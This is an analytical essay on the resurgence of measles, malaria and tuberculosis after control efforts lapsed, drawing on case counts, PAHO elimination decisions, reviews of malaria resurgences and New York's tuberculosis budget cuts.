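Countries also have less incentive to keep up control because some of the benefit goes to their neighbours. A country that suppresses measles bears the whole cost of doing so, and so tends to do less than the countries would choose jointly. If its neighbours suppress measles well, fewer infected travellers arrive and its own programme seems less necessary. Eradication changes these incentives because one country that still harbours the disease can deny every other country the savings. Richer countries then have a selfish reason to pay for the campaign in the last places affected. Barrett argues that countries can have stronger reasons to join an eradication effort than to join international control, provided that outside money supports those that cannot afford it.

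### When cutting back is reasonable

Some cuts to control spending are sensible. Programmes usually prevent the easiest cases first, so the last part of a budget may prevent few cases and might save more lives if spent elsewhere. Philipson argues that eradicating a disease is never efficient if one counts only people alive today, because as the disease becomes rarer, the benefit of another vaccination eventually falls below its cost. Later generations would benefit from eradication, but they cannot help pay for it.

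The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, five years before the world's last endemic case. By then the vaccine's side effects were a greater danger to Americans than the disease, and smallpox did not return. The decision was sound because officials compared the vaccine's harms with the risk that would remain without it. Dividing a programme's budget by the few cases that still occur is misleading because it ignores the cases prevented.

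Histories of resurgence cannot be used to estimate how often cuts to control lead to one, because they cover cases in which the threat came back, and few people write about a disease that did not return. For example, published accounts blame weakened control for most malaria resurgences, but that is not the share of weakened programmes that ended in resurgence. If researchers had documented 70 resurgences after cuts, those could have followed 80 cuts in all, which would make cutting very dangerous, or 700, in which case nine cuts in ten did no visible harm.

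A better study would begin with a list of cuts to control programmes, follow every one, and compare the results with programmes that kept up their effort. It would have to run for years, because a threat can stay low for a while after a cut, in what is called a honeymoon period, and a short study could miss its return. The histories are good evidence of how a lapse brings a threat back, but not of how likely that is.

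### Programmes that kept their funding

Downs observed that agencies founded at the height of public interest usually outlive it and often continue to have some effect. Visibility can help them. Healy and Malhotra cite airport security after September 2001 as prevention that attracted large investments, and note that travellers can see it. They also suspect that governments may overspend on it, so a secure budget does not show that a programme is worth the money.

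A treaty can also help sustain control. In the 1950s Canada and the United States created the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, partly to suppress the sea lamprey, an invasive parasitic fish that had devastated the lake trout. Crews have poisoned lamprey larvae in the lakes' tributaries since 1958. Both governments have treaty obligations to the commission, and anglers and fishing businesses find wounds on their catch when lampreys increase. Such examples have the same selection problem as the resurgences, since programmes with similar protection may have closed and left few records.

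In 1993, after a measles resurgence, the US Congress created Vaccines for Children, which buys vaccines for children whose families might not be able to afford them. Congress made the programme an entitlement, so spending follows the number of eligible children and does not depend on legislators staying concerned about measles. That protects the supply of vaccine, but parents can still decline it.

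## Measles: immunity that runs down as vaccination falls

American vaccination coverage fell despite a guaranteed supply of vaccine. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the share of kindergartners with both doses of measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. That drop of less than three percentage points raised the share of children without protection by about a third.

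### What each school intake adds

Two doses are 97 per cent effective, so two-dose coverage of 95.2 per cent protected 92.3 per cent of the 2019–20 intake and left 7.7 per cent unprotected. By 2025–26 the unprotected share was 10.4 per cent. If the children in one intake met only each other and R0 were 12, R would have risen from about 0.92 to about 1.24. These figures are somewhat too high for both years because they treat every child without a record of two doses as unprotected. Some of those children have had one dose, which is 93 per cent effective, and others may have had both without a record of them.

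National immunity falls only slowly when fewer children starting kindergarten are protected. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated 2026) reports that about 280,000 kindergartners in 2025–26 had no record of both doses. That implies a total of about 3.7 million kindergartners, with roughly 100,000 more unprotected than there would have been at the earlier coverage. Six years at the latest rate would add about 600,000 unprotected children, or less than 0.2 per cent of the US population.

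Measles cases rose far more than that. CDC (2026) counted 285 cases in the United States in 2024, and Parkinson reports 6,943 for 2026 up to 3 December. A change of 0.2 percentage points in national immunity cannot explain a 24-fold increase. The number of cases depends much more on where the unprotected children live and whom they meet.

### How an average hides the places at risk

In a hypothetical state with 100 schools of equal size, 98 per cent of pupils in 95 of the schools have had both doses, but only 40 per cent have in the other five. The state's average is 95.1 per cent, just above the usual target. But in the five schools about 61 per cent of pupils are unprotected. If R0 is 12 and pupils mix only within their school, each case there would at first infect about seven others, while in the other 95 schools each case would infect about 0.6 others on average. Vaccinating every pupil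 in the 95 well-covered schools would raise the state's average to 97 per cent but would not reduce the risk in the five where an outbreak could start.

Real communities can be this uneven. The North American outbreaks began in close-knit communities of Mennonites, a Protestant group, and then spread to other areas with low vaccination, according to the Associated Press. Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Utah and Wisconsin had 60 per cent of the year's US cases by 12 November, according to state figures in USAFacts' *How many measles cases are there in the US?* (2026). Minnesota had 245 cases by early December, most of them in one county, and almost none of the patients had received both vaccine doses.

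Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, argue that governments may do best to concentrate on the places at greatest risk. Officials need vaccination coverage figures for individual schools and districts to do that. In 2025–26 all but 11 states were below the 95 per cent target, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026), so state averages are of limited use.

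### Four countries lose elimination status

Canada was the first of the four. Its outbreak began in October 2024 and caused more than 5,000 cases in nine of the ten provinces. The national health agency said the virus had spread mainly in under-vaccinated communities (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*). On 10 November 2025, PAHO announced that Canada had lost its measles elimination status and that, as a result, the Americas as a region had too.

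A year later PAHO's expert commission reviewed the other countries. It concluded that the same lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). PAHO withdrew their elimination status on 17 November 2026.

The table combines 2025 counts from a PAHO alert (2026) and mid-July counts from a later PAHO risk assessment (2026) with newer figures for the US and Mexico. The US figures come from Parkinson, and Mexico's 2026 figure comes from *US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

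| Country | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026 | Elimination status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5,436 | 1,102 (to mid-July) | Lost November 2025 |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 14,087 (to 12 November) | Lost November 2026 |
| United States | 2,289 | 6,943 (to 3 December) | Lost November 2026 |
| Bolivia | 597 | 82 (to mid-July) | Lost November 2026 |
| Guatemala | 1 | 28,543 (to mid-July) | Kept |

A country's measles elimination status depends on how long the virus has been spreading there, so Bolivia lost its status with a few hundred recorded cases. Guatemala kept its status with more than 28,000 because it had recorded only one case in all of 2025 and its outbreak was less than a year old.

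Accounts differ on which American outbreak exceeded the 12-month limit. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the US outbreaks from 20 January 2025, when a large one began in Texas. The Hindustan Times attributes the loss of elimination status to an outbreak in Utah that began in June 2025. Both had passed 12 months when the commission met. PAHO first planned to review the two countries in April 2026 but moved the decision to the commission's regular meeting in November, so the status changed well after the spread it reflects.

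On the day of the decision, the official US count for 2026 was 5,412 cases, covering the year up to 12 November. Including 2025, the two-year total was about 7,700, and three weeks later it was about 9,200. The outbreaks were speeding up, with almost two-thirds of the cases recorded in 2026 by 3 December coming in the previous 17 weeks. CDC listed 12 deaths for the year and state health departments listed at least 15. Parkinson notes that officials were still working on a common definition of a measles death.

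### Refusal, access, funding and official messages

Refusal is the best-documented reason for the fall in American coverage. All states let children attend school without some vaccines for medical reasons, and most also allow religious or personal exemptions. The share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in the latest year, and 24 states reported rates above 5 per cent. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, so the whole rise since then comes from religious and personal exemptions.

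Refusal does not account for every missing dose. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of both MMR doses, but only about 155,000 had an exemption, so at least 125,000 of those without a record had no exemption. Their parents may have missed appointments, put off the second dose or failed to hand in a form, and the national totals do not separate these possibilities. The case counts do not show who refused either. About 96 per cent of American patients in 2026 were unvaccinated or of unknown status, but CDC combines those two groups, and neither label gives a reason.

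Poor access probably matters more in Mexico. The Hindustan Times describes little public argument about vaccines there but large gaps in health care, especially in remote areas. This is a reporter's judgement, but it is consistent with the outbreak response, in which Mexico gave more than 41 million doses once it brought vaccine to people. In New Mexico, which had 99 cases in 2025, MMR uptake rose by 55 per cent during the response (CIDRAP, *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak*, 2026). Many unvaccinated people were evidently willing to accept the vaccine, but it is harder to tell whether easier access or fear of measles persuaded them.

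The evidence on health-department cuts is weaker. In CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), the Canadian researcher Dawn Bowdish blamed a shortage of family doctors, reduced public health funding and less outreach to religious and rural communities. Her explanation is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion about one country. To test it, researchers would have to compare vaccination rates in districts that lost money or staff with those in similar districts that did not.

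Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in February 2025 after years of casting doubt on vaccines, cannot have caused most of the fall in kindergarten coverage. Coverage was already down to 92.5 per cent in the 2024–25 school year, which began before he took office, and it fell by only another 0.1 points the following year. Canada's outbreak also started before he took office. Many critics still blame official messages, above all his, and CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* says that the rise in cases "coincided" with falling immunization and growing hesitancy under him.

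Official messages could still have influenced later decisions, including the latest rise in exemptions and parents' willingness to vaccinate during an outbreak. When CDC published one set of falling coverage figures, it issued a three-sentence statement that encouraged parents to "discuss vaccination options with their doctors", according to PBS's *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high*. Kennedy has said that he recommends the MMR vaccine, but he has also suggested that some of the reported deaths may be fabricated. So far the case against the messaging rests on timing and plausibility, and nobody has measured how many parents it discouraged from vaccinating.

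### New York's outbreak and the responses since 2025

The United States nearly lost its measles elimination status once before, in 2019, when it had 1,274 cases. CDC warned that year that long-running outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities around New York put elimination at risk, according to CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns*. New York City ordered people in the worst-affected neighbourhoods to get vaccinated and fined those who refused. Health workers gave about 60,000 doses in the affected communities, and the spread stopped in time for the country to keep its status.

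Pennsylvania has had the largest American measles outbreak of 2026, with more than 1,500 cases from April to mid-November. The state health department tried to reach under-vaccinated Amish and Mennonite families, and health workers gave more than 118,000 MMR doses in September and October, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about twice as many doses as in New York, but most of the effort came at least five months after the outbreak began. CDC says it has given about $100 million in extra funding nationwide to respond to measles and other vaccine-preventable diseases. Accounts of these efforts describe offers of vaccine and money, whereas New York also used legal orders.

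New York's compulsory orders and its vaccination drive happened together, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone. The outbreak was also concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, which made it easier to vaccinate the people around the cases than if they had been scattered across rural counties. The same response might have achieved less in 2026, because American schools had by then taken in several years of less-vaccinated children, and a traveller carrying the virus out of New York would have been less likely than in 2019 to take it to a school where nearly everyone was immune.

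### A forecast that events overtook

*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and Maldonado, 2025) examines how long measles would take to become endemic again, meaning that it circulates continuously without new imported cases. The study simulated the arrival and spread of measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria over 25 years. Its model used vaccination rates from 2004 to 2023, according to CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'*.

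*Measles may be making a comeback in the U.S.* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a modelling study in which measles was likely to become endemic within about two decades at what the study called current vaccination rates. At those rates, the model produced about 851,300 cases over 25 years, according to HealthDay's *Declining childhood vaccination may increase risk for vaccine preventable infections* (2025). Drug Topics' *Declining Childhood Vaccinations Could Increase Frequency of Infectious Disease Previously Eliminated* reports that measles did not become endemic when coverage was 5 per cent higher. When coverage fell by half, measles became endemic in 99.8 per cent of simulations, after 4.9 years on average. Rubella also returned in that scenario, but took about 18 years.

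The simulation appeared in April 2025. By PAHO's dates, the United States passed 12 months of sustained spread in January 2026, many years before the model estimated that measles would become endemic. One reason may be that the model's "current" vaccination rates were averages for 2004 to 2023, which were higher than recent coverage. Kiang described that choice as conservative in Popular Science's *US could see millions of measles cases if vaccination rates keep dropping*. The model also did not account for unvaccinated people mixing mainly with one another, according to AJMC (2025).

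Two other omissions have the opposite effect. The model did not include extra vaccination campaigns or greater public caution during outbreaks, so real outbreaks may end sooner than it suggests. A 12-month chain of transmission also doesn't mean measles has returned permanently, since a country can have one and then stop the spread, as Canada has done. The simulated total averages about 34,000 cases a year, nearly five times the US count for 2026 so far. The model predicted the first long chain of transmission too late, but its estimate of the eventual toll of endemic measles remains untested.

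### What it takes to win elimination back

Countries have lost measles elimination status often enough that regaining it is a familiar task. Gibson, Durrheim and O'Connor (2025), in *Eliminating Measles*, count 14 that had lost it since 2016. To regain it in the Americas, a country must submit a corrective plan and then pass the original 12-month test again.

The Americas first lost their measles-free status in 2018 and 2019 because of outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, according to The New York Sun's *America at Risk of Losing Measles Elimination Status* (2025). Both countries eventually stopped the spread, and the region regained its status in 2024. Recovery took about five years, although the rules require only one year without endemic transmission. The region lost the status again about a year later because of Canada's outbreak.

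Mexico's campaign illustrates the work involved. It has delivered 41 million doses, roughly 2,000 for every case recorded since the outbreak began, though many of them also closed immunity gaps that would have caused trouble later. The government says coverage has reached 90 per cent and active cases have fallen by more than 90 per cent from their peak in February 2026, to 14, but it does not expect to regain elimination status until 2028. Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026, and PAHO will review its evidence in 2027. The United States cannot begin its 12-month count until transmission stops, and its case total for the year rose by 15 per cent in the nine days to 3 December.

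## Malaria: control that must be repeated every season

Vaccination usually protects a child against measles for life, but DDT sprayed on a bedroom wall kills mosquitoes for only six months to a year. A malaria programme that relies on spraying therefore provides no lasting protection. If the sprayers miss a season, new mosquitoes live as long as they did before the programme began, and any remaining parasites can spread again.

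### How spraying interrupts transmission

A mosquito picks up malaria parasites by biting an infected person, but the parasites must develop inside it for about two weeks before it can pass them on, and many mosquitoes die sooner. Some important species rest on indoor walls after feeding, where insecticide can kill them. Spraying can therefore reduce malaria without wiping out the mosquitoes, if most of them die before they can pass on the parasites.

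A rough calculation, not taken from any study, shows how much mosquito lifespan matters. If mosquitoes live for L days on average and their daily risk of death is constant, each one that picks up the parasite is infectious for an average of L × e^(−14/L) days. With a lifespan of ten days, about 25 per cent survive the two weeks it takes to become infectious, and the average is 2.5 infectious days. If spraying halves the lifespan, only 6 per cent survive the two weeks, and the average falls to 0.3 days, a reduction of 88 per cent. Draining half the breeding pools would reduce infectious bites by only about half.

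George Macdonald, a British malariologist, made this argument mathematically in the 1950s. His model strengthened the case for a worldwide spraying campaign, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011).

The benefit of spraying disappears when the insecticide wears off, because spraying doesn't normally change the local mosquitoes' underlying ability to spread malaria. Malaria rebounded after several African pilot projects ended. Cohen and colleagues report that in Garki, Nigeria, the share of people carrying parasites rose from under 5 per cent back to about 50 per cent. In Pare and Taveta, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, malaria returned to its old level within three years. These are unusually good tests of cause and effect, because the organizers ended the projects on schedule rather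 than in response to a change in the disease.

Repeated malaria infections give adults partial immunity, which reduces illness but does not stop them from carrying parasites. This immunity fades when control makes infections rare, so a later epidemic can be deadlier. Before the worldwide campaign began, its critics warned of this danger.

### The eradication programme of 1955–1969

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. The plan was to spray intensively for a few years, until almost nobody carried the parasite, and then stop. Mosquitoes would return but find few infected people to bite. Supporters argued that the work was urgent because mosquitoes in Greece had shown resistance to DDT by 1951. Greece had also provided evidence that spraying could stop safely after a few years without transmission.

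Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, describe four phases.

| Phase | Main work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a national malaria service | When the service could begin full spraying |
| Attack | Spray all houses in malarious areas, for about four years | When surveillance indicated that transmission had stopped |
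| Consolidation | Stop spraying; find and treat the remaining cases | After three years without a local case |
| Maintenance | General health services watch for imported cases | When malaria was gone worldwide |

The riskiest step was the move from attack to consolidation. Spraying protected people even where officials did not know who was infected, but consolidation depended on finding nearly everyone who was. According to Nájera and colleagues, nobody clearly knew how to organize surveillance that could detect the last cases. WHO's experts advised programmes to consider local experience and capacity, but campaign managers wanted precise rules. The experts gave them a limit of 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, later lowered to 0.1, along with minimum levels of blood testing. Managers soon used these figures to decide when to stop spraying.

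Money ran short before the programme ended. The United States had provided more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, but stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and recommended control there instead. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, then moved its support to general health programmes. *The Global Health System* lists donor fatigue, insecticide resistance and local opposition to control measures among the reasons for abandoning the campaign.

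Donors sometimes withdrew because a programme had succeeded, and sometimes because it seemed to have failed. In Thailand they phased out aid in 1970, after the share of blood tests showing malaria had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Six years later the share was 8 per cent. In the 1980s the United States ended a project in Zanzibar that it considered a failure, leaving about $1 million unspent. On Pemba, one of Zanzibar's islands, the share of people infected rose from 23 per cent in 1989 to over 60 per cent in 1994.

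### Sri Lanka: from 17 cases to half a million

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, seemed well suited to the plan because it had one main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, and a postal service that could deliver blood samples to the central laboratory within a day. As DDT spraying spread across the island, annual cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 91,990 in 1953. The government reduced spraying in 1954 but quickly restored it when malaria increased, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012).

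The eradication programme began in 1958, when the country recorded 1,037 cases. Officials skipped the preparatory phase and sprayed the whole dry zone, where malaria was endemic. In 1960 health workers surveyed a fifth of the island's infants and found no parasites. In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 of them imported.

Accounts disagree about when spraying ended. Karunaweera and colleagues say the government stopped it in April 1963, except around jungle areas, and resumed it within months in places with new cases. Cohen and colleagues date the end to 1964, when Sri Lanka entered the consolidation phase. If the earlier date is right, most of the year with the record low case count passed without general spraying, and that count would have been falsely reassuring. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* adds that the authorities disbanded many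 spraying teams, which would have made the decision harder to reverse.

Malaria cases rose to 150 in 1964 and kept rising from 1965. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024) describes small clusters that grew in number over three years. Between July and September 1967, officials recorded 800 cases, mostly of *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that can lie dormant in the liver and cause illness long after the first infection. Nobody had noticed its reservoir. Most of the early cases were in new farming settlements and development projects. The parasite then reached crowded places, including the Elahera gem mines and the religious centre of Kataragama, and spread from there to the rest of the malarious area.

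By then the figures had been getting worse for four years. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system failed to react to them and made no use of 30 years of knowledge about when epidemics were likely. Sri Lanka recorded about 538,000 cases in 1969, so the annual total had grown about fivefold a year since 1964. Abeyasinghe and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 million cases in 1967 and 1968 together. Only 58 deaths were reported, probably because *P. vivax* is less dangerous than other malaria parasites.

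DDT resistance probably did not start the epidemic. Sri Lanka's Anti-Malaria Campaign, the government's malaria service, still found DDT effective in tests in 1967 and 1968, and first detected resistance in 1969. But resistance made the recovery harder, and in 1977 the country replaced DDT with the insecticide malathion.

Weather is a stronger rival explanation. *A. culicifacies* breeds in the pools that form when rivers run low, and Abeyasinghe and colleagues say that reduced rainfall in the wet zone contributed to the resurgence. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* counts 20 earlier epidemics between 1868 and 1948. People moving to mines and farms also helped the parasite spread. But dry years were a normal hazard that the programme had to be able to withstand. Most likely, weather and migration affected when and where malaria spread, while the end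 of spraying and the weak surveillance allowed a few cases to become a national epidemic.

### India: a shortage of DDT and several other changes

India's resurgence took longer, and its cause is harder to establish. Cases fell from about 75 million a year in the 1950s to about 100,000 in 1961, according to *Demonstration of indigenous malaria elimination through Track-Test-Treat-Track (T4) strategy*. Cohen and colleagues give about the same figure for 1965. India reported 6.47 million cases in 1976, according to *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India*, which is about 65 times the 1961 figure.

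The United States had supplied DDT for the Indian programme. When that commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough, and its supply in 1965–66 was more than 30 per cent short. Cohen and colleagues consider this shortage a likely key factor. Staff shortages and poor training also left surveillance too weak to find the remaining cases. The programme's design was also flawed from the start because it left out the towns, where outbreaks became more frequent as the urban population grew.

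Resistance to DDT was widespread in India, but according to a study cited by Cohen and colleagues, it was not a primary cause of malaria's return, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective. But those insecticides generally cost more, so resistance could weaken a programme by raising the cost of the same protection.

Nájera and colleagues link severe epidemics in the Indian subcontinent to the strong La Niña of 1975–76, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that alters rainfall elsewhere. Oil shortages had also raised insecticide prices and left programmes with less money. La Niña and the oil shortages may have made the 1976 peak higher, but neither can have started the rise, which began about ten years earlier. The DDT shortage coincided with the start of the rise, but this does not establish how much of the resurgence it caused.

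### What 75 resurgences can show

Cohen and colleagues searched the medical literature in August 2011 for rises in malaria that lasted more than one season in places where control had reduced the disease. After removing duplicates, they screened 927 records and kept 208 reports, which described 75 resurgences in 61 countries. Two reviewers independently categorized every cause suggested in the reports, regardless of how strong the evidence for it was, and settled disagreements by discussion.

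| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of all 75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakened control programme** | **68** | **91%** |
| Funding shortage | 37 | 49% |
| Complacency or poor execution | 32 | 43% |
| War or disaster | 17 | 23% |
| Deliberate halt | 17 | 23% |
| **Greater potential for transmission** | **44** | **59%** |
| Movement of people or mosquitoes | 32 | 43% |
| Development or changes in land use | 19 | 25% |
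| Climate or weather | 11 | 15% |
| **Technical problems, mainly resistance** | **24** | **32%** |
| Resistance to drugs | 15 | 20% |
| Resistance to insecticides | 14 | 19% |

The review's abstract attributes 39 of the 68 programme failures (57 per cent) to resource constraints, while its detailed results attribute 37 (54 per cent) to funding shortages. By either count, lack of money was the most commonly suggested cause.

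The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because most resurgences had several suggested causes, which often influenced one another. In Nicaragua, mosquitoes became resistant to two insecticides when money was scarce and new chemicals would have cost more, so the review counts that resurgence under both resistance and funding. War in Bangladesh disrupted control and displaced millions of people. The review counts how often writers blamed each cause and does not estimate how much of the increase each one produced.

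Of the 45 suggested causes backed by in-depth analysis, 27 concerned weakened control, 15 greater potential for transmission and three technical problems. Weakened control therefore remains the leading explanation, but by a smaller margin. Its 60 per cent share is not directly comparable with the 91 per cent figure, which counts resurgences rather than suggested causes.

Debre Zeit, Ethiopia, has records of both malaria control and malaria cases. Foreign funding stopped in 1974 after a military takeover, and the number of houses sprayed fell from 117,040 that year to 8,139 in 1985. Malaria rose from 1.1 cases per 1,000 people in 1980 to 65.9 in 1989. Even with both sets of records, the cause is not certain, because monthly cases also rose and fell with temperature.

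A lack of spraying does not explain South Africa's malaria resurgence in the 1990s well. DDT had removed an important malaria mosquito, *Anopheles funestus*, from much of the country. The control programme later switched to pyrethroids, another group of insecticides, and a population of *A. funestus* resistant to them eventually returned. Resistance to the main malaria drug may also have contributed. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports that cases fell after the country went back to DDT and changed the drug.

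Cohen and colleagues argue that resistance was usually secondary, because determined programmes often reduced malaria despite it. They concede that resistance may take longer to develop and could matter more in programmes that last. This caveat is important for long-term suppression, because many of the programmes they reviewed weakened before resistance had much time to spread.

The review has other biases too. It excludes places where malaria increased without evidence of earlier suppression, so every resurgence it includes had a control programme that writers could blame. Staff of national programmes may have been reluctant to criticize their own work, and other researchers may have favoured causes they already studied. The review also weights small and large resurgences equally and, like other histories of resurgence, leaves out programmes that weakened without malaria returning.

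### Why complete elimination often lasts

When funding for the eradication programme collapsed in 1969, some countries had already eliminated malaria and others had only reduced it. Chiyaka, Tatem and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment in *The Stability of Malaria Elimination* (2013). Smith and colleagues examined 99 national elimination programmes and found that malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries that had failed to eliminate it, but in only four of the 50 that had succeeded. Two of those four later eliminated it again.

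Imported infections rarely restarted transmission. In the 30 countries with data, health services recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 locally acquired ones, about one local case for every 50 imported. Malaria had once been endemic in all these countries, so R must have been above one then. By the time of the study, most had stopped the measures they had used to reduce transmission.

One possible explanation is that malaria was easier to eliminate in these countries from the start. Their average income per person was $7,598, compared with $2,069 in the countries that failed to eliminate it, and they had about three times as many doctors per person. Malaria had also been less common there in 1900. But these differences did not clearly predict resurgence once Smith and colleagues accounted for whether a country had achieved elimination. Fourteen countries stayed free of malaria despite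 being poorer than any of the four where it returned after elimination. With only four such cases, the analysis could easily miss a real effect of wealth.

Elimination may also make treatment more effective. Where malaria is common, many partly immune people carry parasites without feeling ill, so they don't seek treatment and keep infecting mosquitoes. After malaria has been absent for years, nearly everyone who catches it becomes ill. With *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite, fever usually begins around the tenth day, but the forms that infect mosquitoes take about 12 days to mature, so prompt treatment can prevent most transmission. The parasite also needs about two weeks to develop inside the mosquito, which gives health workers more time to contain an outbreak.

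Smith and colleagues built this feedback into a simplified model. At low values of R0, treatment alone can end malaria, while at high values malaria returns after elimination unless mosquito control continues. In between, malaria can either persist or stay absent permanently, depending on whether people are still partly immune from past infections. A country in this middle range can stop spraying safely only if it has kept malaria away long enough for that immunity to fade, and nobody knows exactly how long that takes.

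Travel patterns may add to the protection, because most travellers go to cities, where mosquitoes usually spread little malaria. In more than half of the malarious countries that Smith and colleagues examined, R was more than 100 times as high in areas over four hours' travel from a large town as in urban areas. These remote places are often the last to eliminate malaria, but few travellers bring it back to them. Local mosquitoes can also change what they feed on. In parts of Europe they switched from people to cattle, though it is unclear how often control causes such a change.

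A country that stops just short of elimination gets much less of this protection. Its last infections are likely to be in remote places with high transmission, where an epidemic can restart without an international traveller bringing the parasite in. Some carriers may still be immune enough to have no symptoms, and *P. vivax* can lie dormant in the liver. Sri Lanka had only six local cases in 1963, but it had not met the plan's requirement of three years without any.

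The striking contrast between the two groups of countries does not prove that elimination made malaria less able to return. According to One Health Trust (2013), Chiyaka and colleagues said the next task was to determine whether elimination had caused some of the changes. The model also may not apply to parts of sub-Saharan Africa where transmission is exceptionally intense.

### Sri Lanka's second campaign

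Sri Lanka took almost half a century to regain the control over malaria that it lost in the 1960s. Epidemics returned in 1975, the 1980s and the 1990s. The Anti-Malaria Campaign's own report attributed the 1982–84 epidemic mainly to badly done spraying, combined with poor rainfall, although officials had at first suspected resistance to malathion. Recorded cases rose to about 265,000 in 1999, then fell to 198 in 2007.

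By then the programme differed from the one of the 1960s. After 1993 it rotated insecticides and used different ones in different districts to slow resistance. In 1996–97 it replaced blanket spraying with spraying in the places at greatest risk, and it later added insecticide-treated bed nets. From 1997 health workers also looked for infections among high-risk groups, including people without symptoms. Despite the civil war, the government maintained spraying and surveillance in the conflict districts, often with higher reported coverage than elsewhere.

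In 2008 Sri Lanka's government adopted a plan to eliminate malaria, with preventing its return as a separate objective. Officials recorded 23 local cases in 2012 and none in 2013, and WHO certified the country as malaria-free in 2016. In 1963 officials had treated a very low case count as a reason to relax surveillance, but the new plan did not.

It is hard to say which change mattered most. Average income more than tripled between 1995 and 2010, a drought in 2001 may have reduced malaria in some areas, and a ceasefire in 2002 made it easier to send supplies to the north. The decline had also begun before 2003, when the Global Fund, an international health donor, made its first large grant.

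Malaria control succeeded without every budget staying at its peak. Abeyasinghe and colleagues found that one of the two districts they studied cut its malaria budget per person at risk by 48 per cent between 2004 and 2009, while the other kept spending stable. National case numbers remained far below their earlier level. Some expensive work may therefore become unnecessary as malaria declines, but finding and treating imported cases must continue while the mosquito remains. In 2014 Karunaweera and colleagues warned that dengue control was already competing for the same resources, and that it was getting harder to interest managers, field staff and policymakers in malaria as cases fell.

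## Tuberculosis in New York: the cost of dismantling a health service

Through the 1970s and 1980s, New York's hospitals still diagnosed tuberculosis and prescribed drugs that could cure it, but the city cut back on following up with patients at home and making sure they took their medicine for months. By 1992 the city had more than 3,700 cases a year, and many patients carried bacteria that the best drugs could not kill.

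### Why patients must finish treatment

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, mainly of the lungs, that spreads through the air when a sick person coughs or speaks. Most infected people are not ill, but the bacteria can stay inactive in the body for decades, a state called latent infection, and cause disease later if the immune system weakens. A city with few cases of the disease can therefore still have many infected people.

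Patients with active disease need several antibiotics for many months. The drugs kill most of the bacteria early, so the fever and cough fade long before the rest die. *Tuberculosis*, a page about the work of Thomas Frieden, who led tuberculosis control in New York, says that patients forget how sick they were and may stop taking the drugs once they feel better. The surviving bacteria can then multiply and make the patient infectious again.

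Stopping early can also lead to drug resistance. In any large population of bacteria, a few can survive a given drug by chance. Doctors prescribe several drugs at once so that each kills the bacteria another would miss. A patient who takes only some of them, or takes them on and off, loses that protection, and the resistant bacteria take over. People who have never taken a tuberculosis drug can then catch the resistant strain. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis resists at least isoniazid and rifampin, two of the most effective medicines.

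### How the money disappeared

In 1969 the federal government spent more than $20 million on grants reserved for tuberculosis control. Between 1970 and 1972 it replaced them with general grants that states could spend on other things. Reichman (1991), in *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, lists the cuts that followed in New York.

| Period | Tuberculosis funding in New York |
|---|---|
| 1968–1973 | Spending runs at $40 million a year |
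| 1974–1978 | The city has a fiscal crisis; spending is down to $23–25 million by 1978 |
| 1979 | The state ends a contract that had paid for half of the programme |
| 1980 | Direct federal support falls to $283,000, from $1.4 million the year before |

US consumer prices rose by almost half between 1973 and 1978, so the real cut over those years was about 60 per cent. The city also closed tuberculosis clinics and hospital beds. Closing beds was defensible because drugs had made long hospital stays unnecessary for most patients, but patients treated at home needed follow-up. Reichman complained that supervised treatment, free medicine and contact tracing were usually the first things cut from budgets.

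Officials got no warning from the case counts, which fell by about two-fifths during the decade of the cuts. *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (Angulo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,590 cases for 1970 and 1,514 for 1980.

### Patients who vanished from treatment

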